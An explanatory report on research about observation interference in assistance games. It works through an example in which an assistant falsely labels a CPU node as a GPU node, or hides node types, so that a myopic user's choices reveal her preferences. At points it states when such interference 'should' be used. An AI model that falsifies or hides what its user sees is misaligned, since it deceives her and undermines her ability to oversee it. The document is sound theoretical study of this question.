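# Observation interference as an implicit preference query to a myopic human

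## What are assistance games, and what counts as interfering with observations?

An AI assistant that shares a person's goals but does not know her preferences can learn them by watching what she chooses. If she considers only the immediate outcome of each choice, the assistant's best policy may be to alter what she sees, so that an ordinary choice reveals the preference it needs to know. The assistant does not need to do this if she plays optimally or can tell it what she prefers.

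Emmons, Oesterheld and two colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University, proved this for a family of mathematical games with one human and one assistant. Their paper, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, first circulated in December 2024 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025.

### The assistance game

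An assistance game has two players, a human and an AI assistant, who receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the human knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the computer scientists who developed the idea, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the players differ mainly in their information, since the person knows her goal and the system has to learn it by interacting with her. Because they share a reward, the players have no conflict of interest, and any failure in the model comes from a lack of knowledge or skill.

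*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the human as a player in a game with the robot. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on solving such games at large scale, also credits Fern and colleagues, whose earlier "hidden-goal" model treated the human as part of the environment. The 2016 paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what she does, assuming she does it well. A robot that adopts the inferred reward function as its own may try to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get coffee. Rewarding the robot for her satisfaction fixes that. A harder problem is that acting efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot. Instead of making coffee as fast as she can while it watches, she would do better to slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

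In a toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ (theta) to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and only she knows it. She moves first and makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so if she considers only her own move, she makes two staples. A robot that expects her to choose that way concludes that she prefers staples by some unknown margin and makes 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own move and gained 4.1 on the robot's. They calculated that, at the optimum, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and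 0.554), whereas a human who considers only her own move does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

They also ran simulations in which a robot learned to navigate a grid from a demonstration. One simulated demonstrator maximised her own reward, while the other took the robot's learning into account. Over 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the second demonstrator did better on every measure.

What a choice reveals about θ therefore depends on the human's policy. If the greedy human chooses two staples, θ is below 0.5, but if the human who teaches chooses them, θ is below about 0.446. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the human's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. An assistant can infer a preference from a choice only if it correctly understands how the human chooses.

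### When neither player sees everything

In the 2016 model, both players see the whole state of the world, and θ is the only hidden information. With real assistants, the user often sees less. An assistant might search the web and return a summary, or run commands on a machine that the user never looks at. Emmons and colleagues therefore studied the partially observable assistance game, or POAG, in which each player may see only part of the state. Shah and colleagues had allowed for partial observability in a 2020 definition but had not studied its consequences.

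The table lists the parts of a POAG, and its right-hand column shows what each part is in a small game from the paper. In that game, an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off by default.

| Part | Meaning | In the logging game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Whether CUDA is installed |
| Aᴴ and Aᴬ | The actions open to the human and to the assistant | Human: run an experiment, or don't. Assistant: install with logging off, or turn logging on and install |
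| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The installation works half the time, with logging on or off |
| Θ | The possible values of the preference parameter θ, which only the human observes | Plays no role: she wants a working experiment |
| R | The reward that both players receive, given the state, both actions and θ | +1 for an experiment with CUDA installed, −2 for one without it, 0 for no experiment |
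| Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ | The observations that each player can receive | A success message, a failure message, or nothing |
| O | The probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions | A message appears only if logging is on |
| P₀ | The distribution from which the starting state and θ come | CUDA is not yet installed |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 for later rewards | Can be 1 |

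The game begins with a randomly drawn starting state and θ, and the human learns θ. At each step both players act, the state changes, both collect the reward, and each receives an observation. Observations, which are governed by O, depend on the assistant's action as well as the state, so the assistant can sometimes change what the human sees without changing the state.

A policy specifies a player's next action, or a probability for each possible action, given any history of that player's own observations and actions. The human's policy can also depend on θ. A pair of policies, one for each player, has an expected total discounted reward of E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ)], and the pair is optimal if no other pair has a higher one. A best response is a policy that maximises this total when the other player's policy is fixed, even if the fixed policy is a bad one. In an optimal pair, each policy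 is a best response to the other, but a best response need not belong to an optimal pair. For example, the robot that makes 90 staples is playing a best response to a greedy human, but the pair is not optimal.

In the logging game, the optimal assistant turns logging on. Without a message, running the experiment gives the human an even chance of +1 or −2, an average of −0.5, so she does better to skip it and get 0. With a message, she runs it only when the installation worked, and averages 0.5.

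Private information is what one player knows and the other cannot work out. The assistant has none if its observations are a function of the human's, so that she can always tell what it has seen. The human always has some, since she alone knows θ. In the 2016 model θ was the only private information, which let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the search for an optimal pair to a decision problem with a single player. This reduction isn't available for POAGs. Finding an optimal pair is NEXP-hard in general, so no method can stay fast for every game as the games grow. The examples in the paper are small enough to solve by hand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a more restricted setting, in which the players repeat the game many times and the assistant observes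 only the human's actions.

### When one signal is less informative than another

An assistant that leaves logging off gives the human a poorer view than one that turns it on. Emmons and colleagues define "poorer" with a test that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell in the early 1950s. Signal A is at most as informative as signal B if someone who receives B, without knowing the state, could produce A from it by adding noise or erasing parts. A is strictly less informative if B cannot be produced from A in the same way. Formally, let P̂(· | s) and P(· | s) be the distributions of A and B in state s. Then A is at most as informative as B if there is a random function F, the same for every s, such that F(X) has the distribution P̂(· | s) whenever X has the distribution P(· | s).

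A status light shows whether a server is up or down, and it is right 90% of the time in either state. A faulty relay then flips the light's reading one time in four. The output is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. A 70% light is therefore at most as informative as a 90% light, because the relay can produce the 70% reading from the 90% reading without any other information about the server.

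No device can turn the 70% light back into a 90% one, so the 70% light is strictly less informative. Suppose a device shows "up" with probability p when the light reads up, and with probability q when it reads down. To match the 90% light, it would have to satisfy 0.7p + 0.3q = 0.9 when the server is up and 0.3p + 0.7q = 0.1 when the server is down. The only solution is p = 1.5 and q = −0.5, which are not valid probabilities.

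The condition about not knowing the state matters because someone who knew whether the server was up could turn a broken signal into a perfect one. Every signal would then count as a degraded copy of every other.

Many pairs of signals have no ranking. For example, one alarm might catch every outage but also ring half the time when there is no outage, while another never rings falsely but misses half the outages. Neither is a noisy version of the other. An assistant that swapped one alarm for the other would change what the human knows, perhaps for the worse for the decision she faces, but it would not give her a less informative signal in Blackwell's sense.

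The test is strict enough to guarantee that a person who decides alone never does worse with the more informative signal, whatever the decision and her preferences, because she could always add the noise herself. This is the classic theorem that the value of information is never negative. It makes interference by a friendly assistant seem pointless, which is why Emmons and colleagues' result is surprising.

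### Interference by an action and by a policy

An assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action has the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward but gives the human a more informative signal, whatever she does. A policy interferes at the action level if it takes an interfering action with positive probability after at least one history.

Because the definition requires equal effects, it excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as a robot blocking the human's view when there is no other way to get a wardrobe up the stairs. An assistant that installs CUDA with logging off is interfering, because it could have had the same chance of success while also giving her a message. The definition does not depend on motive or false belief.

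Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has limitations. It ignores what the human already knows, so hiding the version number of her Linux system can count as interference even if she has already read it and it cannot have changed. It compares only single actions, not random mixtures of them. Whether an action counts as interference can also depend on what would happen after moves that no sensible human would make. They consider these limitations minor because the main results do not depend on them.

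A more serious difficulty is that judging single actions can be misleading. In the paper's example, a human asks her computer for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. She sees which versions are available, while the assistant sees which are compatible but cannot tell her. It can only delete entries from the list before she reads it. This gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions, one for each set of deletions, and all of them interfere except the one that deletes nothing. She then picks a version, and both players receive 1 if it is available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

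The assistant does best by deleting every incompatible version and nothing else. The game guarantees that at least one version is both available and compatible, so the list is never empty, and the human gets a payoff of 1 whichever entry she picks. With the full list, she would have to guess. If four versions were available and two were compatible, a random pick would work half the time. Emmons and colleagues proved that every optimal policy pair in this game includes interfering actions.

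Taken alone, each deletion destroys information. Someone with the full list can strike out versions 3 and 7 without knowing anything about compatibility, but someone with only the shortened list cannot put them back, because she does not know whether they were there. If she knows the assistant's rule, however, an entry on the filtered list means "available and compatible", while the full list contains no information about compatibility. She could not make the filtered list from the full one without knowing which versions are compatible, and she could not make the full list from the filtered one because a missing version may be either unavailable or incompatible. Neither list is therefore less informative than the other by Blackwell's test.

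The policy-level definition accounts for how the assistant's actions depend on what it has seen by comparing whole rules for a step of the game. The assistant's policy interferes at the policy level if, at some step, a different rule would have had the same effects on the state and the reward but produced a more informative signal. Filtering out the incompatible versions interferes at the action level but not at the policy level. Deleting versions at random would interfere at both, because the full list is more informative even for someone who knows the rule.

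The two levels can differ widely. In another of the paper's examples, a display shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 when it is warm, and the assistant can overwrite it with any number. Each overwriting action, judged alone, replaces a signal about the weather with a constant. But if the assistant always writes its best estimate of the temperature, a human who knows this can learn more than she would from the default display.

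### Observing naively and acting naively

The policy-level comparison assumes a human who can take the assistant's rule into account. Real people may not, and Emmons and colleagues defined two ways a human's behaviour can be simpler.

A human observes naively if she takes her observations at face value, as if the assistant had not interfered. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, she acts as though the temperature is 37 degrees and does not treat the reading as a message from the assistant. Formally, her policy is a best response to some assistant policy that takes no interfering actions.

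A human acts naively if, whenever her choice does not affect the state of the world, she picks an action that gives the highest immediate reward. Formally, her action must maximise the expected immediate reward under some belief about what the assistant is about to do. Her choice may still affect what the assistant observes, but she will not accept a lower expected immediate reward to send it a signal. In the paper's words, she "myopically maximizes reward", so "myopic human" is a convenient name for her. The condition does not restrict her choices when they do affect the state.

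It is possible to be naive in one way and not in the other. In the office-supplies game, the human who teaches observes naively, because the robot has no means of tampering with her view and she is right to trust it. She does not act naively. At θ = 0.49 she makes one of each, the worse option for the moment, to inform the robot. (Strictly, the state in that game includes her running stock of supplies, which her move changes. The reward does not depend on the stock, so one can leave it out.)

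In the reverse case, a human knows that her assistant sets the thermometer to 37 whenever it expects rain. She reads 37 and takes an umbrella. She is acting naively, because she chooses the umbrella only as the best option for the walk ahead. But she is not observing naively, because she would have left it at home if she believed the temperature was really 37 degrees.

The human in the package-list game can be naive in both respects. She may believe she is looking at the full list, pick anything on it, and still get the best possible outcome with the assistant's help.

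### Three incentives to interfere

Emmons and colleagues identified three incentives for an assistant with exactly the human's goals to interfere with her observations. First, the assistant may have information that it can convey only by changing what she sees, as with the package list. Second, it may need to learn her preferences when she has no separate way to state them. If she is myopic, her choice may reveal them only if the options look different from what they are, as when two similar computers are made to look very different. Third, if the human makes mistakes, the assistant may do better by making her decision easier, for example by showing her a short summary that names the better of two settings instead of a manual page that also gives the exact stakes.

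The rest of this report is about the preference query. The assistant changes what the human sees, she chooses as she always would, and the assistant learns about her preferences from her choice. The query is implicit because the assistant never asks her a question.

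## How can altering what a person sees reveal what she wants?

A choice reveals a preference only if the options differ in the relevant way. A shopper who picks one of two red cars has not shown whether she would rather have a blue one. In the game that Emmons and colleagues use to illustrate the preference query, the human's options can be alike in the one respect the assistant needs to learn about, but the assistant can make them look different.

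### Two nodes on a cluster

A human wants to run a job on a cluster, a shared pool of computers, and can pick one of two machines, called nodes. Some nodes suit work on GPUs, the graphics chips behind most machine learning, and others suit work on CPUs, which are general-purpose processors. A CPU node has either an Intel or an AMD processor. She has a strong preference about the type of node and a weak one about the brand of processor, and the assistant knows neither. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for another of her jobs.

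By default, she sees an accurate description of the two nodes. The assistant can place a filter between the cluster and her screen. The filter leaves the description of a mixed pair unchanged, but when both nodes are CPU nodes it labels one of them as a GPU node. There are four possible pairs:

| Nodes on offer (first, second) | Honest display | Filtered display |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, CPU | GPU, CPU | GPU, CPU |
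| CPU, GPU | CPU, GPU | CPU, GPU |
| Intel CPU, AMD CPU | Intel CPU, AMD CPU | "GPU, CPU" or "CPU, GPU" |
| AMD CPU, Intel CPU | AMD CPU, Intel CPU | "GPU, CPU" or "CPU, GPU" |

The assistant does not need to know which pair is on offer. It turns the filter on before she looks, and knowing the pair wouldn't help it do better, because the filter already leaves mixed pairs unchanged.

If both nodes are CPU nodes, the human's choice gives a reward of 1 for her favourite brand and 0 for the other. If the pair is mixed, it gives 1 for her favourite type. The assistant's choice on the second job gives 10 for her favourite type and 0 for the other. So on the first job her "strong" preference about types is worth no more than her "weak" preference about brands, and it matters more only because the second job depends on it. Her choice affects the second job only through what the assistant learns from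 it, and a myopic human ignores that.

Emmons and colleagues only sketch the proof, so calculating exact totals requires some added assumptions. We assume that the four pairs are equally likely, that the human is equally likely to favour either type and either brand, and that these two preferences are independent. We also assume that when the filter labels one of two CPU nodes as a GPU node, it picks the node at random, with equal probability.

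Two further assumptions are less obvious. The first is that in a mixed pair, only a node of the human's favourite type gives her a reward. The paper's wording could also mean that a CPU node of the right brand gives a reward of 1 even to someone who prefers GPUs, but then she might be indifferent between the two nodes, and her choice would not reliably reveal her favourite type. The second is that the assistant sees the same screen as the human. If it knew only that she had picked the second node, it could not tell whether she had chosen a GPU label or a CPU label.

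### One user, with and without the filter

Suppose a user prefers GPU nodes and Intel processors. The first node on offer is an Intel CPU node and the second is an AMD CPU node. With an honest display, she picks the first node and earns 1. The assistant learns that she likes Intel but nothing about whether she likes GPUs, because a user who likes Intel and prefers CPU nodes would have made the same choice. It has to guess for the second job, which earns her 5 on average, for an expected total of 6.

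Now suppose the filter is on and the coin puts the GPU label on the second node. She wants a GPU, so she picks that node. It is actually a CPU node with an AMD processor, the worse of the two for her, and she earns 0. But the assistant saw her choose a GPU label over a CPU label, so it schedules the second job on a GPU node, which earns 10. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have picked the Intel node by accident, for a total of 11. Her expected total with the filter on is therefore 10.5.

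The same arithmetic holds for the other three kinds of user. The table compares this outcome with two others in which the display is unaltered but the human behaves differently. Emmons and colleagues do not report totals, so those in the table are calculated here from the paper's payoffs and the assumptions above.

| Display and human | Expected total, both nodes CPU | Expected total, average over all four pairs |
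|---|---|---|
| Honest display, myopic human | 1 + 5 = 6 | 8.5 |
| Interference, myopic human | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 | 10.75 |
| Honest display, coded choice | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 | 10.75 |
| Honest display, free message | 1 + 10 = 11 | 11 |

In a coded choice, the human and the assistant both understand what her pick means. When both nodes are CPU nodes, she picks the first if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, regardless of brand. She loses 0.5 on average, the same as with the filter. If she can send a free message instead, she can pick her favourite brand and tell the assistant her favourite type.

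A mixed pair yields 11 in every row, because a choice between a real GPU node and a real CPU node earns 1 and also reveals the preference. The averages are therefore closer together than the totals for two CPU nodes. If two CPU nodes came up with probability m (the table assumes one half), a myopic human would average 11 − 5m with an honest display and 11 − 0.5m with the filter. The filter raises the average by 4.5m, so it helps even if two CPU nodes rarely come up.

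A cruder way to interfere is to blank the screen. The human would then pick at random, earn 0.5 on average and reveal nothing, for a total of 5.5, compared with an average of 8.5 for an honest display. If the screen instead always read "GPU, CPU", whatever the nodes were, she would again earn only 0.5 on the first job. But as long as she believed the labels, her choice would reveal her favourite type, and the total would be 10.5. A myopic human would thus do better with a completely uninformative screen than with a completely accurate one. The filter does slightly better again because it lets her choose well whenever there really is a GPU node.

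This assistant can make up for her myopia because it controls the display, unlike the robot in the office-supplies game. The filter and the myopic human together earn 10.75, the most any pair of policies can earn without a free message.

### What the proposition states

Emmons and colleagues state the result as Proposition 5.2. There is a POAG in which, for every optimal policy pair, at least one of the following holds:

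- the human is not acting naively, or
- the assistant interferes with observations at both the action level and the policy level.

This game also has an optimal policy pair in which the human acts naively and the assistant interferes at both levels. All of this still holds if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the human any messages it likes.

The proposition is that at least one such game exists, and the node game is the example. It does not imply that an assistant should usually interfere with what a myopic person sees. Interference is also not the only way to reach the best total, since a coded choice does equally well with an honest display. But if the human in the node game is myopic, the assistant must interfere with her display to reach the best total.

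The proof first shows that the assistant must learn the person's favourite type in every optimal pair. If it doesn't, it gets the second job wrong half the time, for an average loss of 5, whereas revealing her type on the first job loses her at most 1.

When both nodes are CPU nodes, the assistant can learn whether the user prefers GPUs or CPUs only from which node she picks. Since there are only two nodes, the assistant can tell the two types apart only if, with any given display, all users who prefer GPUs pick one node and all who prefer CPUs pick the other. Her choice then can't also depend on the brand.

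A compromise doesn't work either. Suppose the human picks the Intel node to signal "GPU" and the AMD node to signal "CPU", except that she picks the Intel node if she prefers CPU nodes and Intel processors. She then gets her favourite brand three times in four instead of half the time, but the assistant gets her type right only three times in four, so the total drops from 10.5 to 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25.

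A myopic human who sees an honest display of two CPU nodes picks by brand. Pairing a myopic human with an honest display cannot be optimal, so either she must stop being myopic or the assistant must change the display. With the filter on, she picks by the type on the label, and the total is the same as with a coded choice. Pairing a myopic human with the filter is therefore also optimal, which proves the second part of the proposition.

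The proof depends on the human preferring one brand to the other. If the two CPU nodes were equally good for her, she could pick the first to signal "GPU" and the second to signal "CPU". She would still be acting naively by the paper's definition, because she would be choosing among options that are equally good for her now. The assistant could then learn her type without the filter. But if she has even a slight preference between the brands, the signal sometimes requires her to take the node she likes less, and a myopic human won't do that.

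The part about messages shows that this incentive differs from the one in the package-list game, where the assistant deletes entries because it knows something it cannot tell the human. In the node game, the assistant could tell her to "pick the first node if you would rather have a GPU", but it would still need the filter, because a myopic human would go on picking her favourite brand. The assistant is missing information about her preferences, and a channel that runs only from the assistant to the human gives her no new way to send it.

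### Why this is interference at the policy level

Knowing the assistant's rule does not help the human here the way it does in the package-list game. Suppose a user knows how the filter works and sees "GPU, CPU". The chance that the label is accurate is one half, and each of the two possible pairs of CPU nodes has a chance of one quarter. With the honest display, she would know for certain which pair she had, a gain of 2 bits of information about the nodes. The filtered display gives her only half a bit.

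She could produce the filtered display from the honest one by tossing a coin whenever she saw two CPU nodes and relabelling one of them. She could not recover the honest display from the filtered one, because "GPU, CPU" doesn't show whether the label is accurate or, if it isn't, which node has the Intel processor. The filtered display is therefore strictly less informative by Blackwell's test, even for someone who knows the rule.

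The filter also meets the definition's requirement of equal effects, because it changes neither the nodes nor their payoffs. It does change which node she picks, and therefore the payoff she receives, but the definition compares the assistant's options while holding her action fixed.

The deletions in the package-list game themselves carry information. *Auditable Bits or Covert Influence?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives an extreme example of this. It constructs games in which every altered signal open to the sender is strictly less informative than an approved baseline, yet the sender's choice among those signals conveys so much that the players need no explicit messages. A choice of signal can convey information only if it depends on something the receiver doesn't already know. The assistant in the node game has no such knowledge. It turns on the same filter whatever the nodes are,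 so the fact that the filter is on carries no information about them.

The node filter makes the human's first decision worse, by 0.5 on average when both nodes are CPU nodes, and she benefits only when the assistant schedules the second job. Filtering the package list, by contrast, helps her with the decision she is making at the time.

### When the query is worth its cost

The paper's numbers make the case for interference an easy one, since the assistant gives up 0.5 to gain 5. Emmons and colleagues don't derive a general condition, but one follows from the same reasoning. Let a be the value of getting her favourite brand now, and B the value of getting her favourite type later. Let q be the probability of the likelier type preference, given what the assistant knows before she chooses, so that q is at least one half. When both nodes are CPU nodes, the expected totals with a myopic human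 are:

- honest display: a + qB
- interference: a/2 + B

Interference is better if **(1 − q)B > a/2**.

The left-hand side is what the assistant gains by learning her type, since without the query it would assume the likelier type and lose B with probability 1 − q. The right-hand side is the loss from making the query, because she ends up with the wrong brand half the time. If the assistant has to set the filter before it knows which pair is on offer, both sides shrink by the same factor, so the condition stays the same.

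With a = 1 and B = 10, the query is worth making when q is below 0.95. If the assistant is more confident than that, it should leave the display unchanged. If the later job were worth only 1, the same as the first, the threshold would drop to 0.5, so the query would never be worth making.

The condition compares averages over people with different preferences, so it can hold even when most of them lose from the query. Suppose 90% of users prefer GPU nodes, and an assistant that did not interfere would schedule every later job on one. With the filter on, those users lose 0.5 each on average, since the assistant would have scheduled their second job correctly anyway. The other 10% lose 0.5 on the first job and gain 10 on the second. The average gain is 0.5 per user, even though nine in ten users are worse off. The assistant shares the goals of whichever user it has, but it cannot tell which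 group she belongs to until it has made the query.

The expected loss can be lower than a/2 if the assistant has some idea which brand she likes. Suppose it is 90% sure that she prefers GPU nodes and, independently, 90% sure that she prefers Intel. The filter can then always put the false GPU label on the Intel node. She gets the right brand if she likes both GPUs and Intel, or if she likes neither. The probability of this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the expected loss is 0.18a, compared with 0.5a when a coin flip decides where the label goes. The assistant still doesn't need to see the nodes, because the filter can apply this rule to any description.

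The assumption that the two preferences are independent also matters. If people who like GPUs tend to like Intel, a user's choice between brands on an honest display gives the assistant a clue about whether the user prefers GPU or CPU nodes. Suppose a fraction c of those who prefer GPU nodes favour Intel, and the same fraction of those who prefer CPU nodes favour AMD, with c at least one half. With the paper's payoffs, an honest display of two CPU nodes earns 1 + 10c. The filter that tosses a coin still earns 10.5, which is better only if c is below 0.95. A filter that puts the GPU label on the Intel node earns 10 + c, because more users get their favourite brand along with their favourite label. That is better than the honest display for any c below 1, so the incentive to interfere disappears only if the link between the two preferences is perfect.

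### Waiting for a genuine choice

One objection is that the assistant could just ask. Emmons and colleagues reply that they have in mind an assistant with many decisions to make, and that asking every time would be cumbersome. But over many decisions, the assistant could also wait until she faces a real choice between a GPU node and a CPU node. Her ordinary behaviour will then reveal her preference without any loss.

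Suppose the game repeats and her preferences stay the same. In each round, she chooses a node, and then the assistant makes a delegated decision that yields a payoff of b if it gets her type right. The pair of nodes is genuinely mixed with probability r in each round. In the current round, both are CPU nodes, and the assistant doesn't yet know her type.

If the AI never interferes, it has to guess in this round, in the next round if no mixed pair comes up (probability 1 − r), and in the round after that with probability (1 − r)². The expected number of guesses is 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r. Guessing loses (1 − q)b on average each time, so if later rewards count as much as present ones, the AI should interfere now when **(1 − q)b/r > a/2**.

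This compares interfering now with never interfering, but the assistant could also wait one round and then reconsider. If it waits, it loses (1 − q)b in this round, but with probability r a mixed pair then comes up and it avoids losing a/2 on the query. It should interfere now if (1 − q)b is greater than ra/2, which is the same condition as before.

The assistant's incentive to alter the display can be much weaker when a genuine choice may come up anyway. Take a = 1 and q = 0.5, and split the later stake of 10 into a hundred delegated decisions worth 0.1 each. If no mixed pair ever came up, guessing every time would lose 5 in total, so the assistant should query at a loss of 0.5. If half of all pairs are mixed, the assistant needs to guess only twice on average, for a total loss of 0.1, so it should leave the display alone. Querying and waiting break even when one pair in ten is mixed. If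 each delegated decision is worth 10, a single guess loses 5, and the assistant should not wait however common mixed pairs are.

Discounting weakens the incentive further because it makes avoiding later guesses less valuable. With a discount factor of γ per round, 1 − γ(1 − r) replaces r in the condition. For example, if γ is 0.9 and one pair in ten is mixed, the divisor rises from 0.1 to 0.19, which cuts the benefit of a query by almost half.

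Preferences that change have a similar effect, since what the assistant learns now may be out of date by the time of a later decision. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' repeated game, the human's preference may differ from round to round, as long as nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. If her preference in one round told the assistant nothing about the next, the query could improve only the decision in the same round, and the condition for it to be worthwhile would be (1 − q)b > a/2.

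The motive that Emmons and colleagues give for interfering is stronger when the assistant has many decisions to make, because it then gains more from knowing the human's preferences. But it may also have more opportunities to learn them without interfering. The query is most useful for decisions that the assistant makes often and the human seldom makes herself, because the assistant then has few of her genuine choices to learn from.

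### Hiding a difference

In the node game, the assistant makes two similar nodes look different. It can also make a query by hiding a real difference. The following variant is not in the paper.

Suppose the two nodes on offer differ in both type and brand, and each combination is equally likely. One might be a GPU node with an Intel processor and the other a CPU node with an AMD processor. This time the first job is the important one. Her favourite type is worth 10, and her favourite brand adds 1. Later, the assistant must make a decision where only brand matters, and it earns D if it chooses her favourite.

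With a full description, a myopic human always picks her favourite type, because getting the right type is worth 10 to her and the right brand only 1. Half the time she also gets her favourite brand, so she earns 10.5 on average. Her choice reveals which type she prefers but not which brand, so the assistant has to guess the brand later, which earns D/2 on average. The expected total is 10.5 + D/2.

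If the assistant hides the types and shows only the brands, she picks her favourite brand. She earns 1 for that and gets her favourite type half the time, for an average of 6. Her choice reveals which brand she likes, so the assistant earns the full D later, and the expected total is 6 + D. Hiding the types is better only if D, the value of the later decision about brands, is greater than 9.

In general, if the favourite type is worth t and the favourite brand is worth w, with t greater than w, hiding the type is worthwhile only if D is greater than t − w. Her brand preference, though minor now, would therefore have to matter a lot later. It could if the assistant were about to buy her a hundred machines from one manufacturer, but this is unlikely if the later decision is another routine job.

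She loses 4.5 from this query, nine times as much as from the false GPU label. With the false label, she loses little by picking the wrong CPU node because the two are worth nearly the same to her, whereas hiding the types makes her choose blindly on the point that matters most to her. Here too, the assistant might do better to wait. If two nodes of the same type but different brands came up, her choice would reveal her favourite brand even with an honest display.

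## Why is interference not needed when the human plays optimally?

In the node game, an honest display does as well as the filter if the human uses her choice to signal whether she prefers GPUs. Emmons and colleagues proved two general theorems of this kind.

In any POAG where the assistant has no private information, at least one optimal policy pair has an assistant that never takes an interfering action and a human who observes naively (Theorem 4.2). In every POAG, even when the assistant has private information, at least one optimal pair has an assistant that does not interfere at the policy level (Theorem 4.7). That assistant may still take individual actions that count as interference, as when it deletes the incompatible versions from the package list.

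### Blurring a signal in one's head

Both proofs rest on the fact that someone with a sharp signal can always turn it into a blurry one. A person with the 90% status light can flip its reading one time in four, and she will then behave exactly like a person with the 70% light. The proof of Theorem 4.2 goes as follows:

1. Start with an optimal pair in which neither player randomises. One always exists, because a random policy earns an average of what several fixed policies would earn, and the best of those does at least as well.
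2. Wherever the assistant would interfere, let it take the more informative action instead. By the definition of interference, this has the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward.
3. Let the human pass what she now sees through F, the random function from Blackwell's test. This gives her a signal with the same distribution as the one she would have received.
4. Let her act on the blurred signal as she would have acted on the original.

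She takes each action with the same probability as before, so the expected total is unchanged and the new pair is also optimal. She observes naively because her policy is a best response to an assistant that never interferes.

The human has to know when to blur her own observations, so the assistant must have no private information. If she can always tell what the assistant has seen, and it does not randomise, she can work out when it would have interfered. She can't do this in the package-list game because she does not know which versions are compatible.

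If F involves a coin toss, the human may also need to remember the result later, but in this model her policy can depend only on what she has observed and done. Emmons and colleagues show that she does not need to remember it. At each step she works out how likely each sequence of past tosses is, given her observations and actions since, and randomises her next action accordingly. Every history of the game then has the same probability as if she remembered.

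The proof of Theorem 4.7 swaps whole rules instead of single actions. The human knows the assistant's rule, so she can blur the output of the new rule without knowing which action the assistant has just taken. But the assistant can mix its actions in any proportion, so there are infinitely many rules. Each might have a more informative replacement, so the swapping might never end.

Emmons and colleagues get around this by choosing, at each step, the rule that leaves the human least uncertain about the state, as measured by entropy, among the rules that belong to an optimal pair. They prove that such a rule exists and that any more informative rule would leave her less uncertain. By the blurring argument, a more informative rule would also belong to an optimal pair, so they would have chosen it instead. Therefore no rule is more informative than the one they chose.

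In the node game, the coin-tossing filter leaves the human with 1.5 bits of uncertainty about which nodes are available, while the honest display leaves her with none. Both belong to optimal pairs, so this procedure selects the honest display.

### From the filter to a code

The coded choice follows from the blurring argument. A filter that always puts the false GPU label on the first of two CPU nodes earns 10.75 on average, the same as the filter that places the label by coin toss. Suppose the screen shows the true labels instead. When the human sees "Intel CPU, AMD CPU", she acts as if the screen read "GPU, CPU" and picks the first node if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. The assistant knows that she does this, so it infers from a choice of the first node that she prefers GPUs.

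If the human tossed a coin in private to decide which node to treat as the GPU node, the assistant would not know how it had landed and would learn nothing from her choice. Both would have to see the same toss or agree on the result beforehand. Agreeing beforehand amounts to having a fixed code.

The theorems need a related condition that the published proofs omit. When the assistant switches from an interfering action to a more informative one, it must still be able to work out what the interfering action would have shown it. This matters because the definition of interference compares only what the human sees, but the switch can also change what the assistant sees. Suppose one action shows a number to both players, while another shows the human that number and a second number but shows the assistant nothing. The first action then counts as interference. If the assistant needs the number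 for a later task and the human cannot pass it on, every optimal pair uses the first action, even though the assistant has no private information. The node game meets the condition when the filter is a fixed rule, because the assistant can look at the honest screen and apply the relabelling itself.

A human who uses the code observes naively, since she takes the accurate screen at face value, but she does not act naively. If she prefers GPUs and AMD processors, and the first node has an Intel processor, she picks that node anyway and gives up a reward of 1. Theorem 4.2 guarantees only naive observation, and Proposition 5.2 shows that it could not also guarantee naive action.

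### In what sense the incentive disappears

According to the paper's abstract, the incentive to interfere "goes away if the human is playing optimally". Interference is then no longer needed, although the filter with a myopic human still earns as much as the honest display with a code.

The myopic human is playing optimally when the filter is on. She and the assistant together earn the most they can without a free message, so neither could raise the total by changing policy, and each is playing a best response to the other. A best response from the human therefore does not guarantee that the assistant will leave her display alone.

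Her best response to an honest assistant also depends on what the assistant does with her choice. She should use the code if the assistant takes her choice of the first node to mean "GPU", but pick her favourite brand if it ignores her choice and guesses. In the second case, with two CPU nodes on offer, picking her favourite brand earns 6 and using the code earns only 5.5.

An algorithm that searched for an optimal pair could return either the pair with the filter or the honest pair with the code. Any small penalty that the model leaves out would break the tie. The honest pair would be better if running the filter reduced the payoff by 0.01, and the pair with the filter would be better if keeping the code in mind reduced the human's payoff by 0.01.

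### Why strangers cannot settle on a code

Emmons and colleagues call the coded choice "implausible" because the human and the assistant would need to have agreed on the code beforehand, and because she would have to follow it instead of her preferences about the nodes in front of her. They doubt that people and assistants will often use actions with real consequences to send messages.

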